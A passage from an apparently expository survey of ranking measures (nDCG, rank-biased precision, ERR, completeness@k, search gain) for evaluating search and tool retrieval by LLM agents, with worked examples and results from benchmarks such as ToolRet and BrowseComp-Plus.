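If DCG's discount is read as the share of people who reach each rank, it implies that 15% of people read a hundred hotel descriptions, which is hard to believe. Carterette cites studies of click records in which rank-biased precision matched real behaviour much more closely than DCG did. DCG still remained far more popular. Carterette suspects this is because it measures something more useful to developers (total gain rather than gain per item), not just because it is more familiar.

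Both measures give an item the same credit whatever stands above it. *Expected reciprocal rank for graded relevance* (2009), by Chapelle and colleagues, calls this a drawback of DCG. A user who has found an excellent hotel at the top has little use for a good one in second place. In *expected reciprocal rank* (ERR), each item has a probability $q_i$ of satisfying the reader, who then stops:

$$\text{ERR}=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{i}\;q_i\prod_{j<i}(1-q_j)$$

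The product is the chance that no higher-ranked result was good enough. A common choice is $q=(2^g-1)/2^{g_{\max}}$, which gives 7/8, 3/8 and 1/8 for grades 3, 2 and 1. A grade-2 hotel in second place adds 0.19 to the score if the hotel above it has grade 0, but only 0.02 if that hotel has grade 3. It adds 1.89 to DCG in both cases.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@5 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
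| RBP, $p=0.5$ | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| RBP, $p=0.8$ | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| ERR | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

(For rank-biased precision, the gains here are $2^g-1$ divided by 7.) C's list can't be improved, yet it scores only 0.29 with $p=0.8$, because there are just three relevant hotels and the reader looks at five on average. Carterette describes this as a trade-off between keeping the model of the reader intact and having a score that evaluators can average over requests. The fourth hotel from the earlier table shows the benefit of keeping the model intact. It lowers C's nDCG to 0.70 but doesn't change its rank-biased precision or ERR, which is correct if the score is meant to describe the reader's experience. Moffat and Zobel likewise object to recall and average precision because a user can't judge what was left out.

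With rank-biased precision, it is also easy to calculate how much missing labels could change the score. An unjudged item at position $i$ can add at most $(1-p)p^{i-1}$, and all items beyond position $k$ together can add at most $p^k$. If C's list were the top of a longer list whose remaining items were unjudged, its true score with $p=0.8$ could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.61. Moffat and colleagues calculate that reducing this uncertainty below 0.05 requires 7 judged results for $p=0.612$ and 60 for $p=0.951$.

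Their own measure, INST, adapts to what the reader hopes to find. If the reader wants $T$ useful items and still lacks $T_i$ of them after position $i$, the chance of reading on is

$$C(i)=\left(\frac{i+T+T_i-1}{i+T+T_i}\right)^2$$

Someone who wants three hotels continues past the first hotel with probability 0.69 if it was fully relevant and 0.73 if it was useless. This is a sensible model of someone compiling a shortlist, but assessors must judge results much further down the list than with rank-biased precision to be equally certain of the score.

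All these readers are people looking at a screen. Whether a language model reads a list in this way is a separate question.

### What theory shows about nDCG

Järvelin and Kekäläinen chose a logarithmic discount because it falls smoothly and not too fast. In *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013) asked whether the choice has a firmer justification. Their first result is that, without a cutoff, nDCG tends to 1 for every ranking method, even a random one, as the number of ranked items grows. The logarithm grows so slowly that most positions in a very long list have nearly the same discount, so order hardly matters. With yes-or-no labels, a random shuffle of 1,000 items, half of them relevant, gets an nDCG of about 0.87.

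The second result rescues the measure. For any two substantially different ranking methods, nDCG will almost certainly pick the same winner on every sufficiently large set of items. The scores crowd together near 1, but their order is reliable. Wang and colleagues call this consistent distinguishability, and show that it depends on how fast the discount falls:

- The logarithm has the property, and so, under somewhat stronger conditions, does $1/i^{\beta}$ with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The latter usually also gives different methods different limits, so the scores don't crowd together.
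- A discount of $1/i$ is the borderline case. Wang and colleagues could neither prove nor rule out that it has the property.
- A discount that falls substantially faster than $1/i$ lacks it. The score depends on a handful of top positions and keeps fluctuating however long the list grows.

An experiment compared two trained ranking methods with a random one on 40 popular web queries, each with 5,000 documents. With a logarithmic discount, the three methods' score curves nearly coincided but stayed in a clear order. With a discount of $2^{-i}$ at rank $i$, the random method scored about as well as the trained ones.

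A fixed cutoff such as $k=5$ is among the discounts that fail, and Wang and colleagues recommend letting $k$ grow with the number of items. nDCG@5 is still useful for agents, because the theorem concerns one request with an ever longer list, whereas a benchmark averages over many requests with short lists. This averaging makes the score more stable than it is for a single short list. An nDCG@5 for one request, like the hotel scores here, is therefore weak evidence about the search service.

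### Objections to averaging

Normalising each request's score before averaging can change which of two services scores higher. Suppose both services handle the Lisbon request and a second request for which only one hotel is relevant, with grade 1.

| Service | Lisbon list | Position of the hotel in the second request | Mean DCG | Mean nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | [3, 2, 1, 0, 0] | 3 | 4.95 | 0.75 |
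| Y | [2, 3, 1, 0, 0] | 1 | 4.46 | 0.92 |

X scores higher on DCG, but Y scores higher on nDCG. The Lisbon request has more gain available, so it dominates the DCG comparison. nDCG divides each request's DCG by the highest DCG possible for that request, which gives both requests equal weight.

*On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko, 2023) proves that such reversals can happen and argues for DCG. On a large recommendation platform, the paper's version of DCG correlated strongly over time with the reward measured from live users, but nDCG did not. When competing systems were compared, though, the differences in both measures matched the direction of the live results, and DCG was sometimes better at detecting a real improvement.

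It is doubtful how far this carries over to agents. Their DCG takes its discounts from records of what users actually viewed, and corrects for what the old system chose to show. It estimates live reward without bias only under several assumptions, including that an item's chance of being seen depends only on its position, and that its value doesn't depend on the other items shown, which fails when a list has two nearly identical hotels. A platform that wants to maximise total reward has good reason to give more weight to requests that can earn more reward. In a benchmark where every request stands for one user with one problem, equal weight seems right. An evaluator who wants a score between 0 and 1 without the reversal can divide the average DCG by the average ideal DCG, as Järvelin and Kekäläinen did for the curves in their case study. This keeps the systems in the same order because the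 divisor is the same for all of them.

A more basic objection is that averaging a score makes sense only if equal differences in the score represent equal differences in quality. Reciprocal rank rises by 0.5 when the first relevant item moves from second place to first, but by only 0.05 when it moves from fifth to fourth. If one service puts the first relevant item in first place on one request and tenth on another, and a second service puts it in second place on both, the first service has the higher mean reciprocal rank (0.55 against 0.50) despite its worse mean position (5.5 against 2).

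Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr make this argument in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) and propose replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones. They also find that a measure with equal steps within each request can have unequal steps across requests. For example, one more relevant item raises recall by 1/3 if three exist and by 1/20 if twenty do. They estimate that this reduces recall's "intervalness" by 10 to 30% and nDCG's by 2 to 10%. *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* (2023) concludes that, strictly speaking, nobody should take the mean of average precision.

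Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replies that the values don't have to be evenly spaced if there is an outside reason for each one. Academic ranks such as "associate professor" only have an order, but each comes with a salary, and a university can average salaries even though the gaps between them differ. In the same way, a list measure assigns each possible list a usefulness, which can also be averaged.

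Moffat's reply seems right, but it leaves the evaluator to justify the values given to each grade. Salaries are facts, whereas the value of a grade-3 hotel relative to a grade-1 hotel is usually a convention copied from earlier papers. An evaluator who can't justify a ratio of seven to one should at least check that the same service wins at three to one. Another safeguard is to count the requests on which each service scores higher, which uses only the order of the scores. Statistical tests also differ in whether they use order or size. On the TREC-7 systems, the Friedman test, which ranks the systems on each request, found some significant differences, while an analysis of variance, which uses the sizes of the differences, found none.

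### Which measure fits which task

The choice depends mainly on how many of the returned items the user needs. Sometimes the user also specifies an order, such as "cheapest first", and then a list sorted by relevance is wrong even if its nDCG is high. *DeepShop* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for shopping agents, uses an LLM to judge whether the result follows the requested order, yes or no. People agreed with 82% of those verdicts. When the sort key is a recorded price or date, a program can check the order exactly.

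| What the user needs | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, taken from the top | Success at 1 | Second place counts the same as last |
| One answer, with some willingness to look | Reciprocal rank, or ERR if there are grades | Nearly blind to alternatives further down |
| A shortlist to compare | nDCG@k, with $k$ the number of items shown | Depends on the gains chosen and on a complete ideal list |
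| Everything relevant | Recall@k, or completeness@k if one missing item spoils the task | Ignores order and useless extras |
| A stated order, such as cheapest first | Direct check of the order | Doesn't show whether the items are any good |

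## Scoring how well the right tools are ranked

Tools are a common case in which one missing item spoils the task. The hotel agent had a single tool, so there was nothing to rank. But *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform with about 8,200 tools. Their schemas add up to roughly 1.76 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than any model tested in the paper can process at once. A search program called a retriever therefore ranks the tools for each task, and the agent gets only the top $k$, here five, so it can't call a tool that the retriever left out.

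### Completeness and sufficiency

Suppose a trip requires `search_flights`, `search_hotels` and `book_hotel`, and the retriever returns five tools. List X has the two search tools at positions 1 and 2 but lacks `book_hotel`. List Y has all three at positions 3 to 5, below two useless ones. With yes-or-no labels, the ideal DCG is 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131.

| List | DCG@5 | nDCG@5 | Recall@5 | All tools present |
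|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: [1, 1, 0, 0, 0] | 1.631 | 0.77 | 0.67 | no |
| Y: [0, 0, 1, 1, 1] | 1.318 | 0.62 | 1.00 | yes |

nDCG prefers X, although the agent can book the room only with Y. The discount was designed for a reader who may stop before the end of the list, whereas the agent receives all five descriptions together. Their order might still influence which tool it picks, but a tool in fifth place is at least available.

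Recall puts the two lists in the right order, but X still scores two-thirds on a task that will fail. Partee and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to find an issue in Linear, a project-tracking program, and then edit it. If the retriever returns only the editing tool, recall is 50%, but the agent can't do the task.

*Completeness@k* gives no partial credit. Let $Q$ be the set of requests, $R_q$ the tools that request $q$ needs, and $L_k(q)$ the first $k$ tools on its list:

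$$\text{completeness@}k=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbb{1}[R_q\subseteq L_k(q)]$$

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Efficient Massive Tool Retrieval*, propose the same test under the name *sufficiency@k*.

Completeness is much stricter than recall when a request needs many tools. If a retriever finds each needed tool 80% of the time, independently of the others, recall is 80% regardless of the number needed, but completeness is 80% for one tool, 51% for three and 26% for six. A request that needs more than $k$ tools can never be complete. As with recall, retrieving irrelevant tools doesn't lower completeness, and the score never falls as $k$ grows. A high score at a large $k$ may therefore only reflect a longer list of tool descriptions for the agent to read.

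Some papers don't report how often the agent would have had every tool it needed. *Multi-Field Tool Retrieval* (Tang, Su and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests its method on five datasets using only nDCG and recall.

### Results on ToolRet

The standard test is ToolRet, which Shi, Wang and colleagues introduced in March 2025 in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*. It merges more than 30 datasets into about 7,600 requests and 43,000 tools in three categories: web services, code functions and customised applications. When the retrievers received only the request, none reached 35% completeness@10 or 52% recall@10 on average across the categories. One reason is that requests and tool descriptions share few words.

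The best average rose to 48.9% when each request came with an extra instruction. However, GPT-4o wrote these instructions based on the correct tools, and most of them describe what those tools do. Real users don't give such hints, so the lower score without them is a better guide to what retrievers could do at the time.

By October 2026 the scores were higher. Partee and colleagues report 45.2% completeness@10 for their company's own retriever, against 28.8% for BM25, a word-matching method. The 45.2% figure weights every request equally, while averaging the three category scores, as in the 2025 results, gives 42.4%.

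Even that figure isn't directly comparable with the old ones, because scores depend heavily on the test setup. BM25's recall@10 on web services is 24.6% in Shi and colleagues' setup and 40.4% in Partee and colleagues'. Partee and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each system's improvement over BM25 in its own setup. By that measure, their retriever improves average completeness by 67%, and the best system from 2025 improves it by 54%. The progress is real, but much smaller than the rise from 34% to 45% makes it seem.

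An overall score also hides a large difference between easy and hard requests. On ToolRet, 55% of requests need only one tool, and for those, completeness just means finding that tool. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) splits the results by the number of tools needed. The table shows completeness@10 in percent for three methods: bge-base, a general model that matches texts by meaning; the first stage of COLT, which was trained on tool data; and decomposition, in which an LLM splits the request into parts and bge-base searches for each one.

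| Tools needed | Requests | bge-base | COLT, first stage | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,402 | 67.2 | 64.2 | 66.4 |
| 2 | 1,937 | 42.6 | 52.5 | 45.0 |
| 3 | 1,089 | 16.9 | 23.4 | 23.3 |
| 4 or more | 533 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 16.9 |
| All | 7,961 | 50.7 | 52.3 | 52.0 |

These scores are higher than the published ones because each request searches only the tools from its own source dataset. The overall scores are within two points of each other, but bge-base is best on requests that need one tool and clearly behind on those that need two or three. *Plan or Retrieve First?* (2026) had already found a similar reversal on nearly 47,000 tools with $k=5$. It compares searching with the user's words to having an LLM first imagine the tools it would need and then searching for those. Which works better depends on whether the request needs one tool or several. Scores on multi-tool requests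 are therefore more useful than overall scores for choosing a retriever for multi-step work.

### Completeness against cost

Zhang then compared retrieval methods on two harder test sets and recorded what each search cost. AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, supplied 345 requests that each need 2 to 12 tools, with a median of six. MCP-Bench supplied 103 tasks over 257 tools from real servers. The table gives recall and completeness at $k=16$ as percentages.

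| Method | AppWorld recall | AppWorld completeness | MCP-Bench completeness | LLM calls per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 18.8 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 0 |
| bge-base | 19.0 | 2.0 | 27.2 | 0 |
| Decomposition | 41.7 | 3.5 | 35.9 | 1 |
| MCP-Zero: choose a server, then its tools | 23.4 | 0.0 | 24.3 | 1 |
| Graph-of-Skills: follow links between tools | 36.6 | 9.6 | 24.3 | 0 |
| AnyTool: an LLM browses a hierarchy | 75.7 | 30.1 | 39.8 | 31 to 38 |
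| COLT, trained on each test set's tools | 70.2 | 32.8 | 58.3 | 0 |

Decomposition more than doubles bge-base's recall on AppWorld but raises completeness by only 1.5 percentage points. AnyTool has higher recall there than COLT but no higher completeness. A developer who looked only at recall would overrate both decomposition and AnyTool.

Two methods complete a fair share of AppWorld requests, but both have drawbacks. AnyTool takes about five minutes and 90,000 to 100,000 tokens per search. COLT needs no LLM calls at search time, but it has to be trained on requests whose correct tools are already known, 90 of them for AppWorld. Zhang used small embedding models and only one LLM, DeepSeek-V3.2, so stronger models might do better with the less demanding methods.

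Completeness doesn't show how close a failed list came to including every needed tool. On AppWorld, 58% of the tools missing from COLT's top 16 were at positions 17 to 50, so a longer list would recover many of them. In 162 of AnyTool's 241 incomplete lists, the main fault was that it found the tool the user's request pointed to but missed another that supplies its input, such as a login. A larger $k$ wouldn't help with that, because AnyTool's lists usually end before position 16.

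To test whether completeness affects the outcome, Zhang gave an agent only COLT's top 16 tools on 60 AppWorld tasks. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks for which the list included every required tool and on 2 of the 39 for which it didn't. Those 39 tasks were somewhat harder anyway, but the agent succeeded on 26 of them when given exactly the required tools.

The link is this tight partly because the agent couldn't search again. In Partee and colleagues' system, where the agent can, the first search returned every required tool in 304 of 327 sessions. The agent completed 276 tasks, so at least 28 sessions failed even though it had every required tool from the start. The first searches missed 24 required tools. Only one of those misses was a retrieval error, and the rest occurred because the agent hadn't asked for what it needed. A low completeness score for a live agent may therefore reflect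 poor planning as much as poor ranking.

### Equivalent tools and broken tools

All these scores depend on a list of correct tools, and large catalogues contain many duplicates. For a request to list historical events on a given date, ToolRet counts only `QueryHistoryToday` as correct, although at least four other tools do the same thing. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, used LLMs to find equivalent tools for 7,360 requests. On average, each request had 5.3 valid combinations of tools instead of one.

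They label whole combinations because tools can't always be swapped one at a time. For example, a login token from one booking service won't work on another. They score each ranked list against every valid combination and keep the best score. This raised nDCG@10 by 5 to 7 points on average for eight retrievers. On web services, BM25's completeness@10 rose from 24.0% to 30.1%.

The new labels also reduced the apparent benefit of training a retriever on tool data. For one pair of models, the trained version's lead fell from 7.2 points to 3.8. Some of that drop may come from how Zhu and colleagues found the equivalents. They checked only the top 20 candidates from Qwen3-Embedding-4B, one of the untrained models in the comparison. On customised applications, that model gained more from the new labels than any other.

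Shi and colleagues defend the single label by arguing that similar tools differ in ways that matter. For example, a search tool with a language setting is better for finding Chinese-language news than one without. That is a good reason to give it a higher grade in nDCG, but when scoring completeness, any combination of tools that can do the job should count.

The opposite error is to label a tool as relevant because of its description when it doesn't work. *GRETEL* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by trying each retrieved tool before ranking it. In one example, the tool that best matches a flight request is dropped because it requires an airline code the user hasn't given. Of the top five candidates from an ordinary retriever, 85% failed the trial. The most common reason, accounting for 42% of all candidates, was that the model couldn't write a valid call, which may be due to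 the model as much as the tool.

*GRETEL* reports three scores side by side, each at a cutoff of 10:

| Score | Before trials | After trials |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.841 | 0.867 |
| nDCG | 0.807 | 0.857 |
| Pass rate | 0.690 | 0.826 |

The pass rate, which is meant to measure whether the tools work for the request, rises far more than recall does, but the evidence is weak. The paper also gives a recall@5 of 0.883, which is impossible if recall@10 is 0.867. In a separate test on 10,000 requests, real trials barely improved on asking an LLM to reorder the list (a pass rate@5 of 0.585 against 0.581). The rate reached 0.629 only when an LLM also invented plausible responses for calls that had failed.

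*AgentSearchBench* bases its relevance labels on trial runs. Its catalogue holds nearly 10,000 AI agents instead of simple tools. For each task, the benchmark runs 20 candidates, and an LLM judge scores their answers from 1 to 5. An agent is relevant if it scores at least 4. On 500 answers, the judge's yes-or-no labels matched those of human annotators 96.67% of the time.

Only 20 agents run for each task, so the choice of candidates matters, as it does in pooling. The candidates come from three retrievers combined. One of the three scores best on the benchmark's concrete tasks, but the labels may favour it because it helped supply the candidates.

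Here, a list counts as complete if it contains at least one relevant agent for each part of the task, even if it leaves out other relevant agents. The best retriever has a completeness@20 of 57.5% and a recall@20 of 27.8%. Under the usual definition, a complete list contains every relevant agent and so has a recall of 1, which means average recall couldn't be lower than completeness.

The benchmark also shows that nDCG can improve without completeness improving. When its 20 candidates were shuffled at random, nDCG@5 was 51.0 and completeness@5 was 61.0%. Tool-Rank 8B, a model trained to reorder tools, raised nDCG@5 to 64.4 by moving good agents up the list, but it didn't cover more of the tasks, and completeness@5 was 60.0%.

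### Ranking requests by the benefit of a call

The items in a ranking can also be the requests themselves. If an agent can afford only 100 web searches for 500 questions, it should spend them where they help most. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measure this by having a model answer each question $x$ once without the tool and once with a forced call. The benefit of the call is the difference between the two scores:

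$$\Delta(x)=s_{\text{with}}(x)-s_{\text{without}}(x)$$

Searching can make a model's answers worse. GPT-OSS-120B described 500 people, products and other subjects, and an LLM judge scored how factual each description was. On the 350 subjects that the model described poorly or moderately well without searching, searching improved 44% of the answers. On the 150 that it described well, searching made 32% worse. Asked about "Sky Blue" without search, the model described the colour and scored 1. The search results were mostly about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, so its answer after searching was about football and scored 0.58.

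A model can therefore call tools about as often as it should and still choose the wrong occasions. On the same task, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching. When it could choose whether to search, it searched on 32% of the questions and still scored 0.85. If it had searched only where searching helped, it would have searched about as often, on 39% of the questions, and scored 0.94. That score is somewhat higher than a model could realistically achieve, because it comes from picking the better of two answers after seeing both scores, and some of the differences will be due to chance.

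nDCG measures the choice of occasions separately from the number of calls. Wu and colleagues rank all the requests by $\Delta$ and use each request's rank as its gain, with the highest number for the most helpful call. For a budget of $K$ calls, they take the first $K$ requests on which the model calls the tool and compare their DCG with that of the best $K$ requests. They plot the result against the budget as a share of all requests.

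Because the gains depend only on how the benefits rank, a model can score well above zero even when its calls do harm overall. Take four requests with benefits of 0.6, 0.2, 0 and −0.4, which get gains of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a budget of two calls. A model that calls a tool for the first two requests scores 1. A model that calls a tool for the last two scores (2 + 1 × 0.631)/(4 + 3 × 0.631) = 0.45, although one call had no benefit and the other did harm. With a small budget and many requests, choosing at random scores about 0.5. Wu and colleagues also report the total benefit of the calls, which is 0.8 for the first model and −0.4 for the second.

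The models chose poorly as measured by nDCG. With the smallest budgets, GPT-OSS-120B and two others sometimes found the single most useful request, but their nDCG fell sharply as the budget grew. Most models also made more calls than the budget allowed, even when the prompt included the number of calls left.

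## Several searches in one task, and what list scores say about the answer

An agent that decides to search often searches more than once. Run C received two lists of hotels after its failed call, so its nDCG depends on which list the evaluator scores.

### Which list to score

| What the evaluator scores in run C | nDCG |
|---|---|
| The last list | 1.00 |
| The best list | 1.00 |
| The average of the two returned lists | 0.76 |
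| The average over all three calls, with the failed call as zero | 0.50 |
| Both lists joined, with full gain for repeated hotels | 0.92 |
| Both lists joined, with no gain for repeated hotels | 0.51 |

Scoring the last list is the right choice if the agent passes that list on to the user. Scoring the best list is lenient, because another search can raise the score but never lower it. Averaging the lists' scores is too harsh, because it penalises a broad first search even if the agent needed its results to write a better second one.

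The joined list is closest to what the model has in its input when it answers, since earlier results usually stay in the conversation. But if repeated hotels get full gain, scores can exceed the maximum of 1. For example, an agent that received C's last list twice would score 1.41. Giving repeats no gain fixes this, but then C's third call adds nothing to its score, and C scores the same as run A.

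Session-based versions of DCG add a second discount, which gives a list less weight when more queries came before it. This makes sense for a person who has to type every query, but for an agent it mixes the quality of the results with the number of searches, and an evaluator can report those two separately.

### Counting each item or aspect once

Recall over the union of the lists avoids the problem of repeats. Let $D_t$ be the set of items that search $t$ returned, $T$ the number of searches, and $Rel$ the set of all relevant items:

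$$\text{recall}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{t=1}^{T}(D_t\cap Rel)\right|}{|Rel|}$$

All four hotel runs score 1, since recall ignores order.

Two different pages can also repeat the same information. α-nDCG, which Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2008, gives less credit for each further page on an aspect of the question that earlier pages have covered. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, use a version in which every aspect $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and the weights add up to 1. The gain at position $r$ is

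$$G(r)=\sum_{j} w_j\, rel_{rj}\,(1-\alpha)^{C_j(r-1)}$$

Here $rel_{rj}$ is 1 if the page at position $r$ is relevant to aspect $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $C_j(r-1)$ is the number of pages above position $r$ that are relevant to that aspect. The rest of the calculation follows nDCG. Repetition is not penalized when $\alpha=0$, and only the first page on each aspect counts when $\alpha=1$. Zhao and colleagues use 0.5, so each further page on an aspect gets half as much credit as the one before.

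Suppose the Lisbon user also asks how to get from the airport to the hotel, and each aspect has a weight of 0.5. There are three relevant pages, two about hotels and one about the airport.

| First three results | nDCG@3 | α-nDCG@3 |
|---|---|---|
| hotel, hotel, irrelevant | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| hotel, airport, irrelevant | 0.77 | 0.87 |

Only α-nDCG gives a higher score to the list that helps with both parts of the request. Zhao and colleagues score an agent's whole run by applying α-nDCG to the results of all searches so far, with a cutoff of 5 after the first search, 10 after the second and 15 after the third.

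Most of the effort goes into labelling. For the benchmark BRIGHT-PRO, experts split 739 questions into an average of 3.7 aspects each, weighted every aspect by its importance, and collected pages for each one. Halving the credit for a second page is a convention, and it may be too harsh if that page confirms a doubtful claim in the first.

### What each search adds

*RAVine* (Xu, Long and colleagues, 2025) scores each search by the new relevant pages it returns. The agents answer 84 questions from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing, using a fixed collection of about 11 million web pages. They have a `search` tool, which returns a list of pages, and a `fetch` tool, which returns the text of one page.

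Their call scores don't need reference calls. The scorer checks the choice of tool for clear mistakes, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist or fetching a page before any search. It then checks separately that the arguments fit the tool's definition and, for `fetch`, that the address is valid.

For the results, let $C(t)$ be the share of all relevant pages that the agent has found after $t$ searches. Search recall is $C(T)$, the union recall defined above. The *search gain* of one search, and search precision for the whole run, are

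$$\delta(t)=C(t)-C(t-1),\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\sum_{t}|D_t\cap Rel|}{\sum_{t}|D_t|}$$

The overall gain is a weighted sum of the gains of the individual searches, and RAVine gives each search the weight $1/T$. All the intermediate terms then cancel:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[C(t)-C(t-1)\bigr]=\frac{C(T)-C(0)}{T}=\frac{\text{recall}}{T}$$

The average gain is therefore recall divided by the number of searches, so it gives no information beyond those two numbers. It falls when an agent searches more without finding more. For example, when the maximum context of Qwen3-8B without its thinking mode grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the model's average number of rounds rose from 9 to 113. Recall barely changed (5.9% against 6.3%), but the average gain fell from 5.0% to 2.3%.

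The searches in run C have gains of 0, 1 and 0, so the average is 1/3. The third search has a gain of 0, although it moved the best hotel from fourth place to first, because search gain depends only on whether a page is new. Search precision, by contrast, counts a relevant page every time a search returns it, so runs A, B and C all score 0.6, and an agent could repeat a good search forever without lowering its precision.

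The nine model configurations that Xu and colleagues tested made so few mistakes in choosing tools and formatting arguments that the paper's tables omit them. But the calls could still be poor. Llama 3.1 8B gave an invalid address in 37% of its `fetch` calls with the shorter context and 58% with the longer one. With a search index that matches pages by meaning, no configuration had recall above 8.8%.

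An agent with low recall can still find many of the facts it needs, because many web pages repeat the same facts. Xu and colleagues score answers by *task completeness*, the share of the important facts that the agent's report covers, with less weight on optional facts. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest recall, at 8.8%, but a completeness of only 24%, while Qwen3-32B in thinking mode had a recall of 5.0% and a completeness of 43.5%.

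Search precision was also only weakly related to completeness, partly because the models often answered from memory. Xu and colleagues attribute a report to memory if none of its searches returned a page labelled relevant, and for some models such reports accounted for more than half of the total completeness score. In the remaining runs, precision and completeness were more closely related. The rule probably overstates memory's role, since a page without that label may still have contained the facts. The models were also small open ones from 2024 and 2025, so their low recall is weak evidence about current agents.

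A training experiment from October 2026 gives better evidence that finding more helps. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer questions that often need several facts. One version learned only from whether its final answer was right. Another also got credit for each search that raised the share of needed facts found so far, with none for repeats. Over seven question sets, this credit raised average F1 (word overlap with the reference answer) from 51.3 to 54.3. The version with search credit found more evidence, but the two answered about equally well when they had the same amount, so the improvement seems to come from better searching.

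Huang and colleagues also tried a stricter rule for giving credit. One of their questions is which dynasty the father of Burma's king of 1171 to 1174 belonged to. Answering it takes three facts: who the king was, who his father was, and the father's dynasty. An agent that finds the first and third has 2/3 of the evidence, but the stricter rule gives it only 1/3 until it also finds the second. This rule tracks progress through the question more accurately, but it helped less in training, with an average F1 of 53.0.

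### Changing the search tool on a fixed corpus

BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues' benchmark with a fixed set of documents, shows how much the search tool contributes to the answer. Each of its 830 questions has on average 6.1 *evidence documents*, which support some part of the answer. Of these, 2.9 are *gold documents*, which contain the answer itself. Every search returns the first 512 tokens of five documents.

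The table compares two search tools: BM25, which matches words, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which matches by meaning. The first two rows show a *static* test, which uses the whole question as a single query. The other rows show GPT-5 acting as an agent that uses the search tool. Recall and nDCG measure retrieval of evidence documents, and nDCG is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Measure | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
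|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10, static | 1.6 | 20.3 |
| Recall@100, static | 4.7% | 47.7% |
| Recall over the agent's whole run | 61.7% | 79.0% |
| Searches per question | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| Correct answers | 55.9% | 70.1% |

The better tool raised accuracy by 14 points and saved one or two searches per question. But GPT-5 still answered more than half of the questions with BM25, even though BM25's static nDCG is close to zero.

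With BM25, GPT-5's own queries found far more of the evidence than a search for the full question did, from a similar number of results. GPT-5 received about 116 results per question (23.2 searches of five documents each) and found 61.7% of the evidence, while the first 100 results for the full question contain only 4.7% of it.

Suppose a question asks for the hotel that a retired rower opened in the town where a certain poet was born. No page mentions the poet, the rower and the hotel together, so a search for the whole question matches pages that happen to share a few of its words. An agent can instead look up the poet's birthplace first, then search for the town's name with "rower" and "hotel". BM25 is good at finding pages that contain a particular name, as long as the agent knows the name.

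The static score predicts accuracy better for agents that search little. Qwen3-32B made fewer than one search per question on average. Its accuracy with five search tools ranged from 3.5% to 10.4%, and ranking the tools by accuracy gave the same order as ranking them by static nDCG. Most of the difficulty is in finding the evidence. When given all the evidence documents, Qwen3-32B answered 83% of the questions correctly. GPT-4.1 answered 93% correctly with the documents, but only 15% when it had to search with BM25.

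The choice of search tool may matter less on a larger corpus. When Chen and colleagues added about 9.7 million web pages, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25. This test is worth repeating with agents that search more often.

### Current results on BrowseComp-Plus

Researchers still use the benchmark and have extended it. *CORE* (November 2026) runs agents on all 830 questions and on two related sets. The agents search about 6 million Wikipedia articles for one set and a web corpus of 400 billion tokens for the other.

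*Self-Evolving Search Index* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for four models, three of them newer than GPT-5. A language model rewrote the index keys, the texts that the search tool compares with a query, but left the documents unchanged. The table shows each model's results with BM25 before and after the rewrite.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | Searches per question |
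|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.1 → 58.9 | 37.5 → 65.8 | 21.2 → 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 36.5 → 64.9 | 39.5 → 69.6 | 19.2 → 16.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 51.0 → 71.9 | 58.7 → 81.6 | 34.0 → 29.0 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 61.9 → 76.0 | 50.3 → 62.8 | 11.2 → 8.8 |

For any one model, recall is a good guide to accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested each model with six combinations of search tool and index. For GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.7-Flash, ranking the six combinations by recall gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. For the other two models, only one neighbouring pair is out of order.

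Recall is a poor guide when comparing different models. With the original BM25 index, Gemini-3.7-Flash found less of the evidence than Kimi-K2.5, but its accuracy was 11 points higher. Recall covers all the evidence documents, while a single gold document can be enough to answer the question. An agent that guesses the right candidate early and confirms it in a gold document will have low recall and a correct answer. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) therefore uses the evidence labels and the gold labels for different diagnoses.

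The official results table, which Tevatron publishes with entries up to February 2026, has larger gaps. Three of its best entries are these:

| System | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, openJiuwen's search system | 80.0 | 54.5 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5, Mixedbread search, submitted by Agentica | 78.4 | 48.9 | 44.7 |
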